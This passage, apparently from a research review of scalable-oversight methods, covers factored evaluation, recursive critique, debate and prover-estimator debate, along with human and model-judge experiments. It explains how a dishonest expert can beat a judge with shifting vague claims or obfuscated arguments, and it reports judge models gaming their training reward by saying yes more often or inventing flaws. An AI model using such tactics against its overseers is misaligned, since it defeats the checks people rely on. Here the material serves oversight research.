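P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The claim looked likely from the quotation alone but very unlikely from the whole review. The opponent had to show this using only 200 characters of quotations. Sometimes a 300-character passage would have been enough. In other cases the necessary context was spread throughout the review, and if the review was 5,000 characters long, the opponent could show only 4% of it.

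In an invented example, a judge who has read the supporting quotation gives the claim a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The review also contains five independent remarks, each twice as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. If she sees one of them, she should lower her estimate to 43%. If she sees all five, the odds fall to 1.5 to 32, and her estimate should be about 4%. Because each remark is weak evidence, the opponent can't settle the matter with a single quotation.

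True claims can fail for the same reason. Twelve failed at this setting, and in six of those cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. A reviewer might show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without ever calling it that. One review had a paragraph about the indignities a character called Ruth suffers, including a stranger in a bar spoiling the plot of the book she is reading. No single sentence gave much indication of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole was positive. Experts' mistakes in writing the claims and arguments also contributed to eight of the twelve failures.

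Ought expected larger trees to handle such evidence better. For example, subclaims could summarise different parts of a review, and a higher-level judge could combine the summaries. But a malicious expert could leave something out of each summary, and the judges had already proved poor at noticing omissions.

### From people to language models

Ought had started trying to automate this work in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One system used GPT-2 to split questions into parts, looked up the answers on Google, and correctly answered about 30% of the questions in a standard set. On numerical questions, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, the model divided the problem the same way a person did only 15% of the time. Ought later built Elicit, an assistant for finding and reading research papers, and has since spun it off as an independent company.

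While working on Elicit, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues developed a way for a programmer to improve how a language model does a task in steps (*Iterated Decomposition*, 2023). The programmer runs the steps on papers with known answers, finds the step that went wrong, and rewrites it or splits it further. On new papers, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% for describing how well participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about language-processing research.

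Scattered evidence was a problem here too. The original system selected one paragraph and answered from it. In the treatment task, it wrongly reported 51 times that a paper didn't give the answer, each time after selecting a paragraph that didn't contain it. To tell whether a trial had used a placebo, the programmers had the model check every paragraph and combine the results, which raised accuracy from 71% to 98%. They had also written a careful series of subquestions about the groups in each trial, but these contributed almost nothing. A simple search for words such as "placebo" was right 94% of the time.

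These programs produced answers instead of judging them, and the programmers used the correct answers to find the faulty steps. Someone choosing between two contradictory answers doesn't know the correct one, so they can't find faulty steps this way.

A model loses some accuracy when it answers each subquestion in a separate context. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured 81.8% accuracy on 1,200 questions with this method and 86.0% with continuous reasoning. But the model was harder to mislead. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points with separate subquestions and by 21.3 points with continuous reasoning. The model didn't see the suggestion while answering the subquestions, though the suggestion could still affect how it chose them and combined their answers.

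The final answer also depended more on the written steps when the subquestions were separate. Inserting a mistake into one step changed the final answer 33.6% of the time with separate subquestions and 9.6% of the time with continuous reasoning. A judge learns little from checking the steps if the model would have given the same answer without them. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, and then repeated them instead of fixing them.

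### Model judges that divide the evaluation

More recent experiments have had models divide up the judging itself. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did this with rubrics, lists of criteria for marking an answer. It used 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a test with questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Each pair has one correct answer and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote both, so when it also acted as the judge, it was choosing between two of its own answers.

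The judge picked the correct answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time when it wrote a rubric from the question alone. Generic criteria can distract a judge, and they may fail to separate two answers that both meet them.

In Shen and colleagues' method, a model writes criteria after seeing the question and eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. It discards duplicates, along with criteria that favour an answer from a weak model over one from GPT-4o. The process repeats until more than 15 proposals have been rejected, by which time a typical list has grown from about seven criteria to about 20. The method then adjusts the weights so that similar criteria don't count several times. With these rubrics, GPT-4o picked the correct answer 73.3% of the time.

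Only part of this gain came from splitting criteria. A simpler rubric, which GPT-4o wrote after seeing the sample answers, already reached 66.8%. Four of the eight samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, and may have contained knowledge that the judge lacked, as the expert references did for Krumdick and colleagues' judges. For Llama 3.1 405B, the samples alone didn't help. Accuracy was 56.0% with them and 57.4% without a rubric, but the full method reached 64.8%. In both cases, one of the filters required knowing in advance which of two models was better.

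Other evaluations take their criteria from a correct answer. *Thomson* (2026) describes a method for marking legal answers in which a model derives each question's criteria from an expert's reference answer. This keeps the criteria relevant, but it requires a correct answer, which is unavailable when two experts disagree and nobody else knows who is right.

A judge can also assess other people's judgements instead of dividing up the answers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants answered the questions. Others read two of these answers and the reasoning behind them, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants compared two critiques, and at the level after that, two critiques of critiques.

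On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at the successive levels. A majority vote among seven original answers, which takes about as much work as the last level, reached 86%. On English reading questions, accuracy rose from 49% to 67%, compared with 57% for the vote. The extra work alone therefore doesn't account for the improvement. But the participants had similar abilities, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

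The researchers then had participants judge answers from models that outperformed them on the questions. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone scored 44% and the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63%. People who compared two of the model's answers scored 69%, and those who compared two of its critiques scored 70%. With one more level of critique, the score fell to 66%. Each set had only about 64 questions, so the levels differ by just one to three questions. Reading the model's answers clearly helped people, but the results don't show that adding levels of critique did.

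Models benefited much less from critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues looked at cases where a model had to compare one correct answer with one incorrect answer, on questions the models often got wrong. Gemma 2 9B then gave the correct answer 42.3% of the time, and Qwen2.5 14B 55.5% of the time. Two levels further up, where they compared one correct critique with one incorrect critique, they scored 51.1% and 52.3%. These are small models from 2024, and current ones may do better, but the extra levels did not give these two the knowledge they lacked.

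Criticism of a judge's reasoning can also be used to train the judge. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to mark answers against rubrics, using a copy of the same model to assess their reasoning and set the reward. On difficult criteria with answers checked by people, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 60.8% to 73.7% after about 130 training steps. On medical criteria, where agreement among doctors determined the right answers, it rose from 82.5% to 85.9%.

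Further training undid some of this. By step 200, accuracy on the difficult criteria had reached 75.9%, but the medical score had fallen to 82.9%. On complete rubrics of the kind used in training, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.7%, below its starting point of 92.1%. The researchers could tell when to stop because they had 100 prompts with verified answers. They also tried having both the judge and its copy give yes-or-no verdicts. The model learned to say yes more often, and the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73%.

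*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a similar loophole in training a model to score mathematical proofs. The model could earn the full reward by correctly predicting an expert's score, even if it invented the flaws it reported. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws existed and justified the score. They still used experts' scores as the ground truth.

### The untested case

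Nobody appears to have published a test of the full recursive method with judges who lack the necessary background. Ought's published trials hid text from the judges instead. The judges in OpenAI's physics experiments did lack the background, but they assessed debates rather than using the recursive method. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a newer recursive procedure and supports it with proofs rather than trials with people.

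The GPQA science questions could serve for such a test, since they have an answer key and non-experts have already attempted them. By the earlier estimate, a non-expert choosing between a right and a wrong answer without help would be correct about 56% of the time, which is the baseline for factored evaluation. Language models could now act as the experts and do much of the lower-level judging, so a tree would not have to take two months. But the strongest models can already answer most of the questions, so using them as judges would not show whether factored evaluation helps judges who lack the background.

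## When does the wrong answer win although the judge can ask questions?

Factored evaluation needs an expert who can find the flaw in a false answer, as the opponent could in the prime-counting example, but in real disputes there may be no such expert. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates about physics problems in front of human judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the judges were careful readers who lacked the background.

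### Vague answers and cross-examination

A dishonest expert can survive questioning by making a vague claim and changing what he means by it whenever someone challenges it. On Project Habakkuk, he might say that the builders had shown the design to work. If the honest expert objects that nobody launched the full-size ship, the dishonest expert replies that he meant the model on the lake. If the judge asks why a model matters, he replies that the same design would have worked at full size.

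Barnes and Christiano dealt with vagueness before harder problems, which makes sense because nobody can refute a claim that has no definite meaning. Their solution, cross-examination, saves a copy of the expert when he makes a statement, so that his opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since, so an expert who wants to switch between the model and the carrier can't rely on it to pick the convenient meaning. He has to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting himself. Nobody can copy a person, so in the version for human experts, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers instead.

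If the experts have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what a debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class thought to be larger. NEXP includes questions whose supporting arguments are exponentially long, provided each step is easy to check. But cross-examination only exposes an expert who changes his meaning. If an expert states every step of a false argument precisely and consistently, without knowing which step is false, questioning his copy won't expose the error.

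### A flaw that neither expert can find

An argument might have 100 steps, exactly one of them false. Both experts know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. The honest expert can only challenge a step at random, so he has a 1% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step and has no reason to reject the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

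Checking more steps helps only slowly. If the judge starts out thinking that a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step, she should raise her estimate that it is sound to 50.3% after one correct step, 52.6% after ten and 67% after fifty. She can't simply distrust long arguments either, because some correct answers need them. A dishonest expert can say that a sound argument must have a wrong step, although he can't tell which one it is, and the honest expert says the same of an unsound argument.

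Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. An honest expert can show with a fast test that it has factors. A dishonest expert claims it has none below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false. But if the honest expert could reliably say which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and no known method does that efficiently for such numbers. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, since the honest expert could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them.

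Their general recipe is more worrying because it requires little knowledge. To defend a false conclusion *F*, the expert picks a related statement *A* that has about a 50% chance of being true. He claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is true, the second claim is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false, but the second counts as true because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and an opponent who knows nothing about *A* can't tell which. The expert can split each claim again the same way. After seven rounds he has 128 claims, one of which is false.

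Barnes and Christiano found that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, with subclaims that sounded like those of an honest expert. The honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano worked out less than half of two of them and already had about 30 claims in each. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest expert on a single claim, which they thought was probably too much to ask. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could locate the flaws.

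Missing background makes the problem worse. A physicist may be right to be 90% confident in an answer because similar problems have always worked out that way, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check. The argument for an answer to a *Thinking Physics* problem can be short for someone with the right concepts and very long for someone without them. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, AI systems face the same difficulty, because an argument can be short in a form an AI could judge but too long to produce in a form a person could judge.

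The Habakkuk experts have an easier task. Both have read the article, so if one misreports it, the other can find the passage. Obfuscation would be a danger if the judge asked whether a pykrete hull would have survived an Atlantic storm, because the answer might depend on hundreds of engineering estimates that neither expert could check.

### Estimating instead of finding

An expert who can't find the flaw can still estimate how likely each step is to be true, but rewarding only the winner would penalize him for doing so honestly. If a step has a 98% chance of being true, an expert who claims 99.99% will look closer to the truth than one who honestly says 98% whenever the step is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced the simple win with a score that depends on the probabilities. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability an expert gave to what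 turned out to be true, the overconfident expert scores 0.02 more than the honest one when the step is true and 5.3 less when it is false, which averages out to about 0.09 less.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes such estimates the whole job of one expert, the estimator. The other expert, the prover, does the arguing:

1. The prover answers the question and splits the argument into subclaims.
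2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be false together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim, and they continue until they reach one that a human judge can decide.

In the last round, the prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly names the direction of that error. In earlier rounds, the reward depends on whether the estimator's new probabilities fit the old ones. The prover also gets an initial reward that is larger on average when the estimator considers the prover's answer likely.

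For the argument with 100 steps, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false, which leaves the conclusion without support. It can do this without finding the false step. To earn a large reward, the prover must find a step whose probability is badly wrong. Almost any step it picks will be true, so the estimate will be off by only 0.01 and the reward will be tiny. If that step contains another argument of the same kind, the error shrinks to 0.0001.

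The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn. If there are *d* levels of subclaims, an honest prover who can answer every subquestion, and whose argument is not too sensitive to small errors, earns on average at least

1 / *ρ*^(*d* + 1),

where *ρ* measures the sensitivity. Against any prover, some estimator can hold the average reward to at most

(share of answers that are correct) / *ρ*^(*d* + 1) + *η*,

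where *η* is an error that can be as small as desired, at the price of more computation. A prover who is right half the time can therefore earn only about half as much as one who is always right. This limit holds even if the prover uses very sensitive arguments.

The limit applies to the average over many questions, so a wrong answer may still win on a particular one. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes *q* × 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. This is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so 100 steps would have to be split into small groups over several levels. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists by constructing one with a procedure that needs the true answers. Developers don't have those answers, so they would have to hope that training finds such an estimator. The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an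 error in an earlier version's main theorem by changing the definition of sensitivity.

### Arguments that fail if one step fails

Under the corrected definition, each sub-answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, and the errors may coincide in whatever way does the most damage. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most *ρε*. If *ρ* is low, a small chance of error in each sub-answer is unlikely to change the conclusion.

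If two thirds of studies say that a drug works and the majority decides, overturning the conclusion means reversing a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If these are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion changes every time, so *ρ* is 4. In the argument with 100 steps, a single error is enough to overturn the conclusion. If the error is equally likely to be in any step, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so *ρ* is 100.

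In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let the opponent object that an argument is too sensitive. One expert splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent can win the debate by proving the objection, or he can pick a subclaim to examine further. He picks at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the main claim is false, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false subclaim at each level.

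| Argument | *ρ* | Chance of catching a lie through two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three reasons is enough | 1 | 100% |
| Two thirds of studies agree, and the majority decides | 4 | 6.3% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and the majority decides | 50 | 0.04% |
| All 100 steps must be true | 100 | 0.01% |

With *ρ* = 4 and two levels, running the debate 47 times gives the opponent a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once. Unlike the prover-estimator guarantee, this one holds for every question, and each side's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no procedure can use substantially fewer than *ρ*^*d* human judgements if it treats them as a black box, using the verdicts without any knowledge of how people reach them.

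The drawback is that a correct answer loses if every argument for it is sensitive. Mathematical proofs usually are, since one bad step ruins them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having software check the mathematical subclaims and leaving the rest to debate. This doesn't help a physicist who can only explain the answer to a newcomer through a long chain of informal steps.

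Sensitivity happens to favour the right answer about Habakkuk. If the ship had several serious problems, any one of which would have stopped it, a mistake about one makes little difference. The answer that blames the commanders is right only if the design was sound, the commanders opposed it and their opposition ended the project, so its *ρ* is 3.

### Questions that don't split cleanly

All these procedures need somebody to divide the question into parts that a newcomer can judge. Ordinary work gives some reason to doubt that this is usually possible. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also an expert in contracts will probably get a better contract than the two of them together. Engineers on a joint project have to keep explaining their work to each other, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a change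 in the software, which someone who sees only the laser would never find.

Ought also had people work on a programming problem in relay, each for only a few minutes, and leave notes for the next person. According to one participant, they kept repeating each other's work until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone.

Comparisons with human organisations can be too pessimistic. Copies of one model would have fewer conflicting interests than people, who have careers and departments to protect. Developers could also design an elaborate way of working once and give it to every copy, whereas a company must teach its methods to each new employee. Teams achieve things that no individual could, and some work, such as that on a production line, divides very well. But people who share a goal still struggle to explain what they know, and one indivisible part may be enough to leave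 the root question undecided.

A tree can favour a persuasive falsehood even when everyone in it is honest. If judges tend to pass along the answers they find most striking, each level filters for striking answers, and a large tree produces many to choose from. Regular checks against experiments or documents should limit this. The relay and the contract are imperfect comparisons because the people in them had to produce a solution, while the judge only has to choose between two answers.

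The Habakkuk question mostly divides well into smaller questions, since the judges at the bottom compare quotations. An intermediate step could still go wrong. A judge asked only whether commanders opposed the project may correctly answer yes. If they opposed it because the engineering was unsound, that answer will make the wrong conclusion look better until another judge asks why they opposed it.

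### Experts who disagree or share a mistake

Some subquestions have no answer that experts reliably agree on, however carefully someone divides the original question. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but are systematically wrong about others. The paper is about using AI agents to research the safety of future AI systems, which requires somebody to decide what a collection of test results implies. A judge who has to decide what a scientific paper implies faces the same difficulty.

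Combining the answers is another fuzzy task. Suppose five reasons support a conclusion, each sufficient by itself and each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all five are wrong only once in 100,000 cases, but if one shared mistake affects them all, that rises to 10% of cases. Bowkis and colleagues warn that misjudging how errors are related can lead to far too much confidence in the overall conclusion, even if each piece of evidence is sound by itself. They expect AI research to have more shared errors than human research, because copies of a model have the same weights and training data.

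They argue that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Prover-estimator debate handles part of the problem. The estimator can specify which errors would occur together, and the definition of stability allows for the worst case, so it would guarantee only that the five reasons fail together no more than 10% of the time. But prover-estimator debate also assumes a rule that gives the right conclusion whenever the sub-answers are right. Counting studies may provide one. Experts who disagree about how much each piece of evidence matters are disagreeing about this rule.

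Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. A judge who questioned two of them would probably have heard no dispute about it. Experiments and a new theory eventually corrected the mistake, but a judge often has to choose before such a correction comes.

The Habakkuk question avoids some of these difficulties by asking what the article supports, so a mistake in the article doesn't matter. If it asked whether the ship could have worked, five quotations from the same article might all repeat one historian's error. The word "fundamental" is vague in either case. Two engineers could agree that the ship needed a refrigeration plant but disagree about whether that was a fundamental problem or an expensive inconvenience.

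### How much the judge must read, and how accurately

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate a judge needs to read. One expert writes out every step of a computation, and the opponent points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step he chose, then checks its result against its two inputs. For a computation with *s* steps, this takes

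log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. They also call this cross-examination, although it uses no copies of the expert. For every question that an efficient debate can settle, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

This number is so small because the opponent has unlimited computing power and can always point straight to the error. The calculation therefore assumes that obfuscated arguments don't occur, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list experts with limited power as an open problem. Li and colleagues' *ρ*^*d* applies when the opponent has to search. The calculation also assumes that the judge never misreads a bit. If she misread 1% of them, she would read all 23 correctly only 79% of the time.

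Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allowed for the judge's mistakes. In their procedure, the judge puts one model's claim through a series of checks, rejecting it as soon as one fails and accepting it once enough have passed. For each round, the user must supply an upper limit *a* on how often a false claim can pass a properly executed check, and an upper limit *h* on how often the judge executes the check wrongly. In a simple version of the calculation, a false claim passes each round with probability at most *a* + *h*. A true claim passes *n* rounds with probability at least (1 − *h*)^*n*, provided the model always answers adequately.

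| False claims that pass a proper check (*a*) | Judge's error rate (*h*) | Checks needed to accept under 5% of false claims | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5 | 95% |
| 50% | 5% | 6 | 74% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 332 | 72% |
| 99% | 1% | No number is enough | – |

The last two rows describe random checks of an argument with one false step in 100. A judge who makes one mistake per thousand checks may reject more than a quarter of true claims. If she makes one mistake per hundred, the guarantee no longer holds, because her mistakes might fall on the checks that would have exposed the false step. Adding checks catches more false claims but also makes her more likely to reject a true one.

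Zhang and colleagues prove what follows from the two limits, but anyone applying the result must establish the limits for their own case. Their example is a conference organiser who checks a schedule for clashes. If the schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks one, checking one at random has a 2% chance of finding the problem, regardless of the model's answers. They also ran simulations in which one model questioned another about difficult exam questions, including GPQA Diamond. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations don't measure how often a human judge makes mistakes.

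The answers are short enough for the Habakkuk judge to check every claim instead of a random sample, provided each claim comes with a quotation. If she misjudges 1% of claims, she would accept an answer with ten true claims about 90% of the time and one with nine true claims and one false claim less than 1% of the time. She might well be that accurate when comparing a claim with a quotation. Nobody has established a similar limit on how often judges miss what the quotations leave out, and Ought's judges often missed such gaps in the arguments about film reviews.

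## Does hearing both sides argue help a judge who lacks the background?

In a debate, both experts can say whatever they like, unlike the opposing expert in Ought's film-review experiment, who could reply only with quotations. Each debater defends one answer and attacks the other, usually over a few rounds, and a judge who has read the whole exchange picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models, with the judge's pick as the reward.

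In a debate about Project Habakkuk, one expert might cite the *MythBusters* boat, and his opponent might respond with the team's doubts about a full-sized ship. The first expert then has to concede the point, deny it or explain it away. If he lies again, his opponent can attack the new lie too. Debate rests on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that survives an attack. If so, the honest expert has an advantage, and the judge's chance *p* of picking the right answer rises above 0.5 even though she knows nothing about ships.

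In factored evaluation, the judge has to think of subquestions, which Ought's participants found hard. In a debate, the experts raise the points they think will decide the question, which should help a judge who doesn't know what to ask. But one judge reads the whole debate, so a striking opening or a rhetorical device can affect how she interprets the rest.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters who could see the whole image claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. The debaters chose which pixels to show but could not falsify them, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

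### Stories the judge has not read

In the early studies with people, researchers hid a text from the judge, usually a long story with multiple-choice questions. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew the story write an argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole story were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. They did improve when given selected passages from the text. A follow-up study that added a round of counterarguments also found no gain.

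Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts*, where the experts could argue at greater length and quote from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued unopposed for an answer that was correct half of the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the experts in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any arguments. This raised the value of being right, 2*p* − 1, from 0.20 to 0.76, which would be a strong training signal. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without any arguments.

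Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive. More capable consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether the answer they defended was right or wrong.

These debates not only exposed bad arguments but also showed the judge the few sentences that mattered in a long story. Parrish and colleagues' judges benefited from selected passages without any help from the arguments, so finding quotations may account for a good part of the later gains. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) interpret the literature this way in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, because debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. A well-chosen quotation is less useful to a judge who lacks training in physics.

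In a 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, weaker models judged stronger ones. When a text was hidden from the judges, they were more accurate after a debate than when they answered directly. The results were mixed on tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics, programming and logic. Carro and colleagues found that a debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. They suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability is moderate.

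Debate beat consultancy on all of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline. The researchers gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. In open consultancy, a harder comparison, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses, so a judge who always believes it is as accurate as the consultant. Debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy overall. It made judges more accurate when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer and less accurate when it had chosen the right one.

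### When the judge knows which answer the model prefers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested open consultancy with people who lacked the background. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants also read two model-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer.

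Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the questions the model had got wrong, however, those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. If the two groups did equally well on the other questions, the overall gap of four points implies a gap of 16 points on these. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but Kenton and colleagues had found the same pattern with model judges.

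Accuracy is a poor way to score judges if their verdicts will be used as a reward. A judge who always accepts the model's answer is right 75% of the time, but she accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, so her Youden's index *J* is zero and the model learns nothing from her verdicts.

Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so they accepted about 62% of its wrong answers. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they accepted about 82% of its right answers, which puts *J* at about 0.2. They were less accurate than someone who always accepts the model's answer, but their verdicts would have made a better reward.

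Some of that 0.2 was luck, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the right answer this time and did not overtly contradict itself later. Participants only had to agree with it. In a few other cases, they clicked the wrong button or learned nothing useful. In 40 cases, or 21% of the model's wrong answers, they caught it contradicting itself or pieced the right answer together from its replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model that is consistently wrong or is deliberately hiding an error.

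Participants who read both arguments also trusted the model less. Because the model was usually right, the probabilities they gave were further from the truth on average. Their Brier score (the average squared error of a probability, where lower is better) was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other participants.

### Research that confirms a wrong answer

These participants could not look anything up, but in a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers first saw the model's answer and reasoning, and the model was again right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. For example, one question offered two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed in a single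 word, and the list included looking up the exact meaning of that word in each translation.

The list of suggested questions did not help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Specialists later judged that only about 40% of the questions would be useful to a non-expert. This is discouraging for a judge using factored evaluation, who also depends on good subquestions and may have to ask a model for them.

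Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong, though less so. This happened even among freelancers who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for anything the model had said. A model's explanation of a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who checks them one by one will keep finding that the model is right.

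Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them beat all 106 freelancers, with 90% and 88%, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With ten people, the wider spread may be chance, but we would also expect it if seeing an answer first pulls both good and bad researchers towards that answer.

An earlier result had looked more promising. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that questioning the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from that study and found that, on the factual exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.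 There was no such difference on the questions about stories.

People may simply have asked more about harder questions, so these figures don't show that asking did harm. But they fit a simple strategy in which people answer for themselves when they know and accept the model's answer when they don't. Suppose a person is sure of her answer on 30% of two-option questions, is right on 95% of those, and accepts the model's answer on the rest. If the model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question, together they are right

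0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 74%

of the time, which is better than either would manage alone. If the model is right 97% of the time, together they score 96.4%, and she is now making it slightly worse. The benefit came from what she knew and the model didn't, not from any skill in judging arguments, so it disappears as models learn more. A judge who knows nothing about the subject never had it. Nor can she accept the model's answer when she is comparing two samples from the model, because both answers are the model's.

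### People who don't know the subject

Judges who lack knowledge of a subject often still have opinions about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI debate aids assessment of controversial claims*, had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were more accurate after a debate between two models than after a consultancy with a single model, and the improvement was largest for those who started with mainstream views. Most people had already heard a lot about both subjects, so it is hard to know how much debate would help on an unfamiliar one.

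Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people were likely to have weaker opinions, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and embryo models grown without sperm or eggs. They kept the answers of 507 people across five experiments. Each person first said which of two general claims was true, for instance that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The person then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they usually chose between the same statements again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each wrote three turns of up to 100 words.

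Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people in the consultancy group. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but part of the difference between the two groups' changes comes from their starting points, because the debate group began well below chance and the consultancy group began at chance. The final scores differ by about nine percentage points, a gap that random variation could easily produce in groups of this size.

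Two other groups help settle this because they read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, so their answers at that stage can be added to the main group's. One improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%. The main group therefore improved the most of the three, and it also had the most room to improve. The counts for all three groups together are as follows.

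| General belief before the debate | People | Right before | Right after | Value of being right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 181 | 65% | 70% | 0.40 |
| False | 143 | 28% | 44% | −0.12 |
| All | 324 | 48% | 59% | 0.17 |

With the groups combined, people started close to chance and finished clearly above it. After reading the debate, 58 people changed from the wrong statement to the right one and 25 changed the other way. If debate had only unsettled people, about as many would have moved in each direction. In the consultancy group, 16 people moved towards the truth and 18 moved away from it.

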